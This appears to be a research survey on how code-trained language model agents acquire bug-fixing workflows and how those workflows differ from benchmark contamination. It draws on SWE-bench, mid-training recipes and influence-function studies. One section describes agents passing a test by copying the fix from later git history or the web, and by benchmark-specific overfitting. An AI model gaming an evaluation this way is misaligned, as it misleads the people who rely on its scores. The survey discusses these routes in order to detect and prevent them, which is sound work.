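# Internalised workflows in code-trained language models: where they come from and how to tell them from contamination

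## How a coding agent fixes a bug, and what could explain its success

A large language model is a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Some of that text is source code from GitHub, a website where programmers keep and discuss their projects, along with bug reports and the record of every change. Models with this training can repair programs as well as write them, and their repairs tend to follow a recognisable order. They look for the code at fault, sometimes trigger the bug to see it happen, change the code and then test the change. Their instructions usually set out this order, but Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plan to Action* that models follow much of it even without such instructions. An *internalised workflow* is an order of steps that a model follows by default because of its training.

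Whether a model has such a workflow affects how we should interpret its test results. Researchers usually measure repair skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring, and a model can do well on one for reasons that have little to do with its method. Its training data may have included the answers or other material from the project, its habits may happen to suit those tasks, or it may come across the answer on the test machine while it works.

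### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so a *coding agent* combines one with a program that runs its commands. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a command, for instance to search the project's files for a word. The program runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model submits its change or exhausts its budget. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, calls the surrounding program a harness; many papers call it a *scaffold*. It supplies the tools, the standing instructions and the feedback.

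*daVinci-Dev* (2026), a paper on training models for this work, puts the loop in symbols. A task consists of a repository $R$ (the project's files in some state), a problem description $q$ and a way of judging the result, typically a set of tests. At step $t$ the model chooses an action and gets back an observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid h_{t-1}, q), \qquad o_t = \mathrm{Obs}(a_t, R)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the list of all earlier actions and observations, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training that stay fixed during the run. The *trajectory* is the full record, from the problem description through every action and observation to the final verdict of pass or fail. This notation separates what the model has before the task (all of it in $\theta$) from what it receives during the task (through $q$ and the observations).

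Scaffolds differ in how much help they give the model. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave it special commands for searching, a viewer that shows a hundred lines of a file at a time, and an editor that rejects changes with syntax errors. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of 300 repair tasks with these tools and 11% with an ordinary Linux command line. Later models need less help. The same group's newer scaffold, *mini-swe-agent*, has an agent of about a hundred lines of Python and gives the model only the command line. It scores above 74% on a standard benchmark, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. It also appends every step to a single list of messages, so researchers can later study exactly what the model read.

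Agentless is at the other extreme. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes it as replacing the open loop with a fixed sequence of localisation, repair and validation, so the order of steps in an Agentless run tells us very little about the model. Most scaffolds fall between these extremes. They let the model choose its next command but put a *plan*, a suggested sequence of steps, in its prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that nothing in the scaffold enforces this plan. When an agent works in a sensible order, the order may therefore come from the scaffold, the prompt or the model's weights, and it is an internalised workflow only if it comes from the weights.

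### Where the weights come from

Developers train a coding model in roughly four stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a huge general collection of text and code. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, an NVIDIA paper (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model usually sees this material in stretches of only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and that the material includes almost no agent runs.

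*Mid-training* continues the prediction task on more specialised and much longer documents. NVIDIA uses sequences of 256,000 tokens, long enough for many whole repositories and histories of changes, and agent trajectories make up about a tenth of its training mixture. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates selected examples of good work, which for a coding agent are mostly complete trajectories.

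In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. The reward can be very sparse. For the coding stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the developers ran a test suite once, at the end of each episode of tens to hundreds of commands, and gave no credit for intermediate steps.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

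Most research on these questions uses *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) or a related benchmark. To build SWE-bench, the researchers started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge if they accept them) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged requests that resolved an *issue* (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and discarded every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

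Some of these were unfair. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user had reported that the scikit-learn library ignored one of its settings. The test for the official fix required a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent never sees. An agent that passed would presumably have got the wording from somewhere other than the issue. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task, and dropped any task in which at least one of them found a serious fault. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of those that remained.

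For each task, the agent gets the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix. It does not see the tests or the *gold patch*, which is the original human-written fix. When the agent has finished, the evaluators apply its change and run two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is fixed, and the pass-to-pass tests check that the rest of the program still works. The *resolution rate* is the share of tasks on which every test in both groups passes. The evaluators do not compare the agent's change with the gold patch, so a quite different fix can also pass.

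The benchmark's tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% come from five projects. The annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than fifteen minutes for 39% of the tasks and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%. For the tasks under fifteen minutes, the gold patch changes five lines on average. All the tasks come from public repositories, and half of the issues date from 2020 or before. OpenAI warned at the release that models had probably seen the tasks in training, and in 2026 it stopped using the benchmark to measure leading models.

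*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. The benchmark draws on private company code and on code under copyleft licences, which create legal obstacles to using that code in commercial training.

### Four phases of a repair

Liu and colleagues divide a repair into four kinds of step, each with a letter:

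- *Navigation* (N): the agent searches for, opens and reads files in order to find the relevant code.
- *Reproduction* (R): it writes and runs a new test that shows the bug, before it has changed the program.
- *Patch* (P): it edits the program itself.
- *Validation* (V): it runs its own tests, old or newly written, after the edit.

The same command can therefore count as reproduction before an edit or as validation after one. Running the project's existing tests counts as neither; the researchers classify it separately as regression testing. These rules reduce a long trajectory to a short string. For example, an agent that reads, reproduces, edits and checks is recorded as NRPV, and one that reads, edits and submits is recorded as NP.

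Liu and colleagues say that software developers have used the NRPV order for years. It makes practical sense because a programmer has to find code before she can edit it. Reproducing the bug before patching it is useful because a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code is evidence that the edit made the difference, whereas a test run only afterwards might have passed all along. For the same reason, SWE-bench requires a test that goes from failing to passing. The order is only rough. People often trigger the bug first, because the error message points to the faulty file, and they go back and forth between editing and testing. They may skip reproduction for an obvious slip. Early agents behaved similarly. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 runs opened with either a reproduction script or a search, and from about the fifth step settled into alternately editing and running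 code.

### One bug, five routes

Suppose that a small Python library, here invented and called pocketclock, displays timers. A user reports that after exactly one hour the display reads "60 minutes" when it ought to read "1 hour". The cause is in a file called `text/units.py`:

```python
def format_duration(seconds):
    if seconds > HOUR:
        return plural(seconds // HOUR, "hour")
    return plural(seconds // MINUTE, "minute")
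```

The first condition is false at 3,600 seconds, because 3,600 is not greater than 3,600. The maintainers fixed this in 2019 by changing `>` to `>=`. The bug has since become a benchmark task, with one hidden test that checks for "1 hour" at 3,600 seconds and others that check half an hour and two hours. An agent can pass in at least five ways.

The agent may use a *general workflow*. It searches the repository for "minute", finds the function and reads it. It writes a three-line script that prints the text for 3,600 seconds and sees "60 minutes". It changes the comparison, runs the script again, also tries 3,599 and 7,200 seconds, and submits the fix. The agent could do all of this without having seen pocketclock before.

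Alternatively, the agent may *remember the fix*. In that case, the 2019 pull request was in the training data, and the wording of the issue is enough for the agent to recall the changed line. It opens the file only to make the edit, then submits immediately. *Contamination* means that the task or its solution was in the training data. A model may have seen a fix without being able to recall it, so contamination makes recall possible but doesn't prove that an agent relied on it.

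*Repository familiarity* is a weaker kind of knowledge. The model has never seen this particular fix, but it was trained on a lot of pocketclock's code and has learned that the project keeps its wording in `text/units.py`. It opens that file without searching, though it still has to work out what is wrong with the comparison. In a project of several thousand files, the search may be most of the difficulty.

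The fourth route is *benchmark overfitting*, in which the model learns a method that suits only this benchmark. For example, training might leave the model with the habit of searching for a word from the issue, making the smallest plausible edit in the first source file that contains it, and submitting without a test. This often works when most fixes are a few lines long, and it works here. If the same comparison had appeared in three files, the agent would have fixed only one of them. The model may also overfit to a scaffold, for example by relying on one program's editing command. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with several scaffolds to reduce this kind of overfitting.

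Finally, the agent may *look the answer up* during the test. If the snapshot still contains the project's later history, the agent can list the 2019 commit with one command in Git, the program that records changes, then print its contents with another and copy them. With an internet connection, it could read the current version of the file. To prevent this, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) altered the official SWE-bench Pro environment so that agents could not get the solution from the Git logs. Singhal and colleagues removed runs with such leaks from their training data.

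All five runs can end in the same patch:

```diff
-    if seconds > HOUR:
+    if seconds >= HOUR:
```

Each run produces the same patched code, so each passes the evaluators' tests and scores one point. The final state of $R$ is the only part of the trajectory that affects the verdict. A resolution rate of 70% over 500 such verdicts is therefore compatible with any mixture of the five, and two models with the same score could have different mixtures.

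The trajectory gives more information than the score about why an agent succeeded, but not always enough to identify the cause. A lookup usually leaves a visible command. Memory of the fix, familiarity with the project, and a good guess from the wording of the issue can all appear as the agent going quickly to the right file. A lookup reaches the agent through an observation, so an evaluator can block it by removing the later history and the network connection. The other four explanations depend on what is stored in the weights, which changes to the test machine can't remove.

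A workflow is a procedure for choosing what to do next based on what the agent has seen so far, whereas contamination is knowledge of particular items. A workflow should carry over to tasks that did not exist when training ended. If a user reports a new bug in pocketclock next month, an agent with a general workflow can proceed as before, but remembering the 2019 fix won't help. Familiarity with pocketclock will still help with the new bug, but not with a company's private code. The overfitted habit is harder to tell from a general workflow, because it keeps working on new tasks as long as they resemble the old ones. Even when a workflow carries over, it does not guarantee success, since an agent can write a bad reproduction test and then validate a wrong patch against it.

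More than one of these explanations can be true of a single run. An agent may search for the file, write a script that reproduces the bug, and then fix it with a line it has memorised. The run would still produce a perfect NRPV string. The workflow and the memorised line can also have the same source. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that some models were fine-tuned on successful trajectories from SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a model trained on such a trajectory gets both the order of the steps and the answer from it.

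## What models learn from repositories, commits and pull requests

GitHub data shows little of the order in which a developer makes a repair. The pull request that fixed pocketclock in 2019 would contain the user's report, the changed line in `text/units.py`, a short message from the developer and probably a new test. It would omit the search that led her to that file, the script she ran to see "60 minutes", and an earlier attempt that broke the two-hour case. Git stores successive states of the files, and developers do most of their searching and checking between those states. *daVinci-Dev* describes the result as a mismatch, because the training text consists of finished work but an agent has to start by finding the relevant file among several thousand.

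Some evidence of the process survives. Users often paste an error message into a bug report, which preserves the output of their own reproduction even if the developer's is missing. A pull request with several commits preserves some corrections, and reviewers' comments preserve some objections. Build servers keep logs of failed tests. But these pieces are stored in different places, and nobody recorded them as a sequence. Developers of coding models have worked hard to turn them into something closer to an agent's run.

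### Cleaning the record

Most pull requests are poor training material as they stand. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, collected 16.4 million of them from 274,000 repositories. About 38% changed no core source code in the languages of interest, 25% appeared to come from automated accounts, and 24.5% lacked a merge or an approval. These groups can overlap. Only 18.6% of the pull requests passed all of their filters.

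The researchers then fixed two problems in the remaining examples. Developers often write "Fixes #123" without describing the issue, so the researchers copied the issue's text into the training document. Standard diffs also locate changes partly by line number, and those numbers become wrong if someone adds lines earlier in the file. The researchers therefore converted each diff into *search/replace blocks*, which quote just enough of the old code to occur only once in the file and then give the new code. They applied every block to the old file and discarded the example unless the result matched the real new file exactly.

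Including the linked issues and replacing ordinary diffs both improved results. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 27.8% of SWE-bench Verified after mid-training on the Python pull requests and then fine-tuning. It solved 25.7% when the training documents lacked the linked issues, 24.4% when they used ordinary diffs, and 17.6% with fine-tuning but no mid-training. Using the full corpus of two million pull requests in 12 languages raised the score to 30.6%.

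Unusually, Zhu and colleagues also measured parts of the job separately. Mid-training on the full corpus raised the share of patches that apply without error from 81.8% to 95.2%, the recall of files that needed changing from 74.3% to 80.7%, and accuracy at finding the right lines from 46.6% to 52.2%. So the model improved more at writing well-formed patches than at finding the code to change. We can't tell from these tests whether it also learned to order the steps, because the scaffold, a simplified version of Agentless, fixed the order in advance.

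### Exercises and imitation runs

A pull request can supply several separate exercises. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, did this on a large scale at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (The lead author is Zonghan Yang, not the John Yang of SWE-agent.) They took merged pull requests from repositories with at least five stars, a rough sign that somebody uses the project, and made four kinds of exercise from them:

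- Given the issue and a list of the project's files, name the files to edit. The correct answer is the set of files that the developer changed.
- Given the issue and the contents of those files, write the edit.
- Given the issue and the list of files, name the test files that matter.
- Given the issue and those test files, write a test that reproduces the bug.

These exercises totalled about 50 billion tokens. The researchers applied a *loss mask* to the questions, so the model read them but was not trained to predict them. Where an issue had a discussion, they put the discussion at the start of the answer to the editing exercise so that the model would learn to produce some reasoning before the code.

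Another 20 billion tokens consisted of "commit packs", which keep a pull request's commits in their original order and pair each commit message with its code change. This format is closer to an agent's trajectory, in which a sentence of reasoning usually comes before each command. The resemblance is imperfect because developers normally write the message after the edit, when they already know what they have done.

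Yang and colleagues also constructed artificial agent runs. They had snapshots of many repositories but often no working environment to run the code in, so they gave a model tools only for searching and reading. Once the model had named at least one correct file, they let it open some wrong ones too, and inserted a remark in which the agent realises that the file needs no change. They then appended the developer's real commits as if they were the agent's own, using the commit message as the reasoning and the code change as the action, and ended the run with a stop command. In the notation of the previous section, such a run is NP. It contains no reproduction or validation because nothing in it could be executed. The model was trained to write reproduction tests in a separate exercise, which did not show when in a repair to write them.

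*daVinci-Dev* objects to teaching the skills in isolation. An agent has to base its edit on what it has just found and read, so the paper keeps the issue, the files and the edits together in one document. It applies this format to about ten million pull requests, which make 68.6 billion tokens. Its printed example comes from Pylons/waitress, a web server written in Python:

| Part of the document | Content | Where it comes from | Step it stands for |
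|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | The project's name and a one-line description | GitHub | None |
| Issue | A report that the server strips certain unusual bytes from header values, although the HTTP standard allows them | GitHub | The task |
| Pull request | The developer's title and description, which refers to issue 432 | GitHub | None |
| Relevant files | `src/waitress/task.py` as it stood before the change | Worked out from the fix | Finding and reading |
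| Summary | An explanation of what the change does and why | A language model that had seen the fix | Planning |
| Commit message | A note that the change removes a call to `strip()` | The developer, reworded by a language model | Reasoning before the edit |
| Edit | A search block that includes `value = value.strip()` and a replacement without that line | The fix, converted | Patching |

The parts of the document come in a sensible order, but they leave out much of the difficulty of the work. The researchers identified the relevant files by checking which ones the developer had changed, so the document contains no failed searches or files that turn out to be irrelevant. A model that already had the answer wrote the plan. The document doesn't show any commands being run or any errors. It also includes the developer's description of the solution, which an agent would not have.

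To supply the missing feedback, the same researchers built working environments from pull requests and recorded another language model, GLM-4.6, attempting the tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold, up to four times each. This produced about 18,500 runs that passed the tests and 55,500 that did not. They kept the failures for mid-training because those runs contain error messages and the agent's responses to them. The runs total 3.1 billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with the pull-request data. The order of steps in them comes from GLM-4.6 and its prompt, so they don't show how people work.

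### NVIDIA's recipe

The most detailed public account of how such ingredients combine is the mid-training recipe that Singhal and colleagues published in October 2026. Its longest run, of 500 billion tokens, used this mixture:

| Source | Share of training tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and pull requests | 40.8% | Merged changes with code context, linked issues and review discussions |
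| Repositories | 20.0% | Whole projects, with related files next to each other |
| Pretraining replay | 20.0% | A sample of the material from the end of pretraining |
| Agent traces | 10.0% | Trajectories from more than ten scaffolds |
| Long-context data | 5.0% | Other long documents |
| Diff data | 3.0% | Edits across several files, and histories of single files |
| Build and test logs | 1.2% | Output from build servers and computer systems |

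The replay data is meant to keep the model from losing general abilities while it specialises. The researchers filtered most of the other sources separately. A language model checked whether each pull request with a linked issue matched that issue, and flagged problems such as partial fixes and issues too vague to act on. The researchers kept a repository only if enough of its files import one another (at least a fifth in most languages), because many public repositories are collections of unrelated scripts. Most of the agent traces were those left after the researchers reserved the best for fine-tuning and removed runs that never finished or got stuck in loops.

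Masking makes training ignore commit hashes, authors and dates in the file histories, because a model could only guess them. In the agent traces, it makes training ignore everything the tools returned, so the model learns to predict the action $a_t$ from the history $h_{t-1}$, but not the observation $o_t$ (in the notation of the previous section). In NVIDIA's tests, a model trained with tool output masked went on to solve 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.5% without the mask. (Both figures are low because the test used an earlier version of the fine-tuning data.) Singhal and colleagues suggest that learning to predict long file listings and error logs may use up capacity that the model needs for its own actions. However, Yang and colleagues deliberately trained on observations in their manufactured runs, and *daVinci-Dev* used no mask in mid-training, so the size of NVIDIA's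 effect may depend on its data.

All four teams removed the SWE-bench projects from their pull-request data. NVIDIA also removed copies of those projects, and files that contained solutions to other coding benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues also looked for identical files, long shared sequences of code and similar issue descriptions. They then sorted the 500 benchmark tasks by similarity to the closest document in the Python training data. If leaked answers had been helping, the model should have done best on the most similar fifth, but it solved 25% of those tasks and 31% of the least similar fifth.

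These checks cover only the data added in mid-training. NVIDIA's repositories came from the company's own pretraining corpus, and the researchers had to remove the SWE-bench projects, which suggests that the base model had already been trained on them. A "decontaminated" recipe can therefore produce a model that has learned the benchmark's repositories well. Comparisons between two versions of one base model are still valid, since both had the same pretraining.

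### What agent traces add

NVIDIA tested the contribution of the traces directly. The researchers took one base model, mid-trained it for 100 billion tokens with the full mixture, and did the same again without the agent traces. They then gave both versions, and the untouched base model, identical fine-tuning on another 100 billion tokens. The scores are percentages of tasks solved on the first attempt:

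| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Natural data only | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| Natural data and agent traces | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 repair tasks in other programming languages, and Terminal-Bench has 89 varied command-line tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the natural data (repositories, pull requests, logs and so on) added 0.8 points, and the traces added another 3.0.

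The natural data may mainly supply component skills, such as understanding how files depend on each other, while the traces supply much of the working sequence, such as what to do first, how to respond to a failed command and when to stop. There is good evidence for the claim about skills. In one of NVIDIA's tests, the model reads the full history of changes to a file and must write out the file's final state. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training without any diff data, it got 1.3% of the files exactly right. When diff data made up half of the mixture, it got 29.8%. This ability would help an agent that has edited a file several times know what the file now contains.

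The claim about sequence is less certain. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, so the 0.8-point difference could easily be noise. When they later re-tested the fine-tuned base model and the full-mixture model with more attempts per task, the gap was 2.0 points instead of 3.8. The model without traces also saw many examples of agents at work, because the fine-tuning data held about 430,000 trajectories. The experiment therefore measures what traces add in mid-training when many more follow in fine-tuning. A model could have learned its whole workflow in fine-tuning and still produced these results.

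Some results in *daVinci-Dev* avoid this problem because the models had no fine-tuning. Those models could work as agents only if their mid-training had included real agent runs. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on the runs alone solved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified, and adding Python pull requests to the mixture raised this to 54.8%.

Mid-training on pull requests also helped less when more agent training followed. With a small set of trajectories for fine-tuning, mid-training on all the pull-request data raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 38.0% to 46.4%. With a larger and better set, it raised the score only from 56.6% to 58.2%, and the Python pull requests alone gave no gain (56.5%). Perhaps good trajectories teach some of the same skills, or perhaps the score is harder to raise from a higher starting point.

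Yang and colleagues came closer than the others to looking at the steps themselves. They fine-tuned four versions of their model, from the raw base model to the final one, on the same 5,016 agent runs. The scaffold's prompt described five stages: explore the repository, reproduce the error, edit the code, run the test again and check unusual cases. Another language model labelled every turn with its stage, so the researchers could work out how many tasks each agent would have solved if it had submitted its first complete edit without testing it. Over three attempts at the 500 tasks, the agent built on the base model had 484 correct fixes at that point, and the agent built on the final model had 605. Continuing to the end of the run added 94 and 113 more, respectively.

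Most of the improvement was therefore present before the agent tested anything. The four agents had the same prompt and the same runs to imitate, so the experiment varied their skills while keeping the source of the order of steps fixed. It shows that earlier training made the steps more effective, but not where their order came from. The final model had also been through reinforcement learning, so training on pull requests doesn't account for all of the improvement.

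Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 491 successful agent runs, one of which had already been mid-trained on pull requests. Working as an agent, the mid-trained model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Verified, against 19.5% for the other. But its better knowledge of code did not make it less likely to get stuck in a loop, which happened in 24.7% of its runs and 23.7% of the other model's.

Almost all of these results are scores, which can rise because an agent follows a better order of steps or because it carries out the same steps more competently. A more direct experiment would train models with and without agent traces, remove the plan from the prompt, and count how often each model reproduces a bug before editing. NVIDIA's recipe provides limited evidence about behaviour. On SWE-bench Pro, agents ran out of space for their history in 91 of 2,193 runs without mid-training, and in 13 after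 500 billion tokens of it. The mid-trained agents evidently kept their histories shorter, but the comparison used the full mixture, so the natural data, the traces or both could be responsible.

### Procedures in pretraining data

A model may learn some procedures in pretraining, even if the sequence comes mostly from agent traces. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. It examined which pretraining documents most affected a model's answers, and whether they contained the answer or a method for reaching it.

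The obvious way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the two models, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. For a document $x$ and an answer whose log-probability under the model is $f$, the influence is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta^*)$$

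Here $\theta^*$ is the trained weights and $\mathcal{L}(x, \theta^*)$ is the model's error in predicting the document. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ gives the direction to move the weights that would increase this error fastest. Training moves them the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ gives the direction that would make the answer more probable. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training error and corrects for how easily the weights move in each direction. A document has a high positive influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable. For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is too large to compute, so the researchers used an approximation.

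The researchers applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation. The researchers then ranked five million passages from the pretraining data by their influence on each answer.

The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential passages in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though some of the answers appeared elsewhere in the sample. Passages that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions too, even when the numbers differed. Many of the top-ranked passages explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that calculated one. For the larger model, at least one such passage appeared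 in the top 100 for each of the 20 slope questions. Code was heavily over-represented among the most influential passages in general, both those that made the answer more probable and those that made it less so.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a learned procedure, not retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the passages that mattered may have been too rare to appear in a sample of five million, but they think this unlikely for such elementary arithmetic. The study also ignored the effect of fine-tuning. Calculating a slope takes two subtractions and a division, whereas a code repair can take dozens of commands, each chosen based on the last result. The study makes it more plausible that models can learn a workflow from ordinary text, but it falls well short of showing that they do.

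Later work has extended the idea. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data and found that code examples helped with mathematics and mathematical examples helped with code, although each subject benefited most from its own examples. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before any normal text, and the models then learned language, code and informal mathematics faster and better. "Procedural" has a different meaning there, since the data contains no instructions for doing anything, but the result suggests that a model can learn something useful from the structure of a process before it knows any facts about the world.

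In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) put influence functions, the method behind the 2024 study, through a harder test. They note that earlier studies of pretraining data, including that of Ruis and colleagues, had not explicitly verified that high-scoring passages had the property that mattered. They trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact, checked that the model had learned it from those sentences, and then tested whether influence functions identified them. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Ruis and colleagues had also done a removal test, though on fine-tuning data. Deleting the most influential documents and retraining reduced accuracy more than deleting the same number at random. The slope passages are therefore probably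 a fair guide to the kind of text that helped, but a high rank does not prove that a model learned the procedure from that particular page.

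## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning settle on a default workflow

The last two stages of training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both use whole repairs, and either can change how often a model reproduces a bug before editing. Fine-tuning teaches the model to do this about as often as the example repairs do. Reinforcement learning then makes the habit more or less common, depending on how well it works compared with the alternatives.

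### Imitating complete runs

In fine-tuning, as in mid-training, Singhal and colleagues mask the tool output, so training counts only the model's errors in predicting the agent's own reasoning and commands. In the notation used earlier, the loss for one run is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, q)$$

Suppose one of the examples shows a stronger model, the *teacher*, repairing pocketclock. The history contains the issue, a search for "minute" and the contents of `text/units.py`. The teacher's next action is a three-line script that prints the text for an input of 3,600 seconds. Training makes such a script more probable after a similar history. The student gets no explanation of why the script is useful, apart from any reasoning the teacher wrote before it.

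Over thousands of examples, the student learns frequencies. If the teacher writes a reproduction script at this point in a fraction $f$ of its runs, and the student does so with probability $p$, the student's average loss on that choice is

$$-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p=f$. With enough examples, a student therefore reproduces bugs about as often as its teacher did in similar situations, even if nobody chose that rate. The teacher's habits may have come from a prompt. Singhal and colleagues keep each scaffold's instructions in the training text, so when those instructions include a plan, the student sees both the plan and the steps that follow it. The student could reduce the loss either by learning to follow plans or by learning to take those steps whether or not there is a plan.

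Developers often fine-tune only on runs that pass the tests, which changes how often each workflow appears in the training data. Suppose a teacher model reproduces the bug first in 30 of 100 runs and solves 60% of those, and patches directly in the other 70 and solves 40%. The filter keeps 18 runs with a reproduction and 28 without. A student that imitates these 46 runs will reproduce the bug first about 39% of the time, compared with the teacher's 30%, although the developers selected only for success.

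### Do the runs have to end in a correct fix?

Filtering by tests is expensive, because every repository needs a working environment and a good test suite. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, looked for a way to do without it. Their method has the teacher work on each piece of code twice. In the first run, the teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague instruction to fix one of 51 types of problem related to it. It makes some change, and then describes the change as a pull request in the format of an example from SWE-bench Verified. In the second run it sees only this description and tries to make the same change again. The researchers compare the patches $P_1$ and $P_2$ from the two runs line by line:

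$$\text{recall} = \frac{|P_1 \cap P_2|}{|P_1|}$$

A recall of 1 means the second patch contains every changed line of the first, and a recall of 0 means it contains none. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on up to 7,400 second runs with different levels of recall. Stricter recall thresholds did not clearly produce better models, as they should have if verification mattered. The scores on SWE-bench Verified all fell within 2.9 points of each other, and runs with zero recall worked about as well as the rest, as did the first runs, which had no reference patch.

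Correctness may still matter. The statistical test gave $p=0.066$ with only three evaluations per condition, so it could have missed a real difference. Recall measures agreement with the teacher's untested first patch, so a run with zero recall may contain a different, correct fix, and a run with full recall may repeat a mistake. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn from a failed run how to turn an intention into a relevant edit. They expect that verification or reinforcement learning may become necessary once the model has learned what it can from unverified runs.

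The student did not need to see the end of the run either. Some runs slightly exceeded the student's limit of 32,000 tokens. When the researchers cut the last few steps from 3,000 such runs and trained on the rest, the student solved 43.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 40.6% after training on 3,000 runs that fitted completely. The researchers suspect that the longer runs came from harder tasks and that the final steps are mostly the routine of submitting. When they cut long runs without regard to how much was missing, the student solved only 37.5%.

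The teacher's reasoning made a much larger difference. A student trained to imitate 4,200 complete runs scored 41.0%, but one trained on only the commands from those runs scored 23.0%, no better than the 24.4% that Qwen 3-32B scored without this training. The commands came in the same order in both cases, so the order alone was apparently not enough to learn from. Imitating runs without reasoning may also have taught the student to stop reasoning.

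Imitation can also teach a model about a particular project. Shen and colleagues trained one student model on 8,000 runs in Django, made without reference to the benchmark's issues, and it solved 52.2% of the benchmark's Django tasks. A student trained on 10,000 general runs solved 45.6%. Neither training set contained the tasks or their fixes, so the difference seems to come from familiarity with the repository. A higher score after fine-tuning on trajectories therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has learned a better method.

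The inherited steps can be fragile. The student models learned from runs in the SWE-agent scaffold, and Shen and colleagues found that even small differences in another scaffold's tool format could disrupt their behaviour. In one type of failure, the model got stuck in an endless loop, verifying edits it had already applied correctly. To reduce this fragility, Singhal and colleagues mixed traces from many scaffolds.

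### Scrambled demonstrations

If a model can learn from a run without a correct ending, the useful part may be how the steps connect. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on mathematics in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They collected 4,618 long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct final answers. The solutions contain written-out reasoning, checks and some abandoned approaches. They then corrupted the solutions in various ways and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each corrupted set.

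Some of the changes affected the content of the steps but left their order alone. The researchers replaced digits with random ones, for instance, which could turn a line into "1+1=3". For the other changes, a language model split each solution into steps, and the researchers shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other solutions. They left the final write-up after the thinking intact. The figures are average accuracies over four sets of competition problems:

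| Training examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Undamaged solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All thinking steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

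Training on solutions full of wrong arithmetic gave the model most of the benefit of training on correct ones. Training on solutions with shuffled steps gave it no benefit, although every step was correct and belonged to the problem. The result for fully random digits shows that some correct content is necessary, so the paper's subtitle goes too far in claiming that structure, "not content", is what matters. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because the average gives equal weight to four problem sets, one of which has only 30 problems. For example, removing a fifth of the sentences with reasoning words lowered accuracy more than removing half of them.

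The model that learned from shuffled steps copied their senseless order. Over 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. In another comparison, the researchers used ordinary short solutions, which are orderly but include no second thoughts. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 84.8% to 70.4%.

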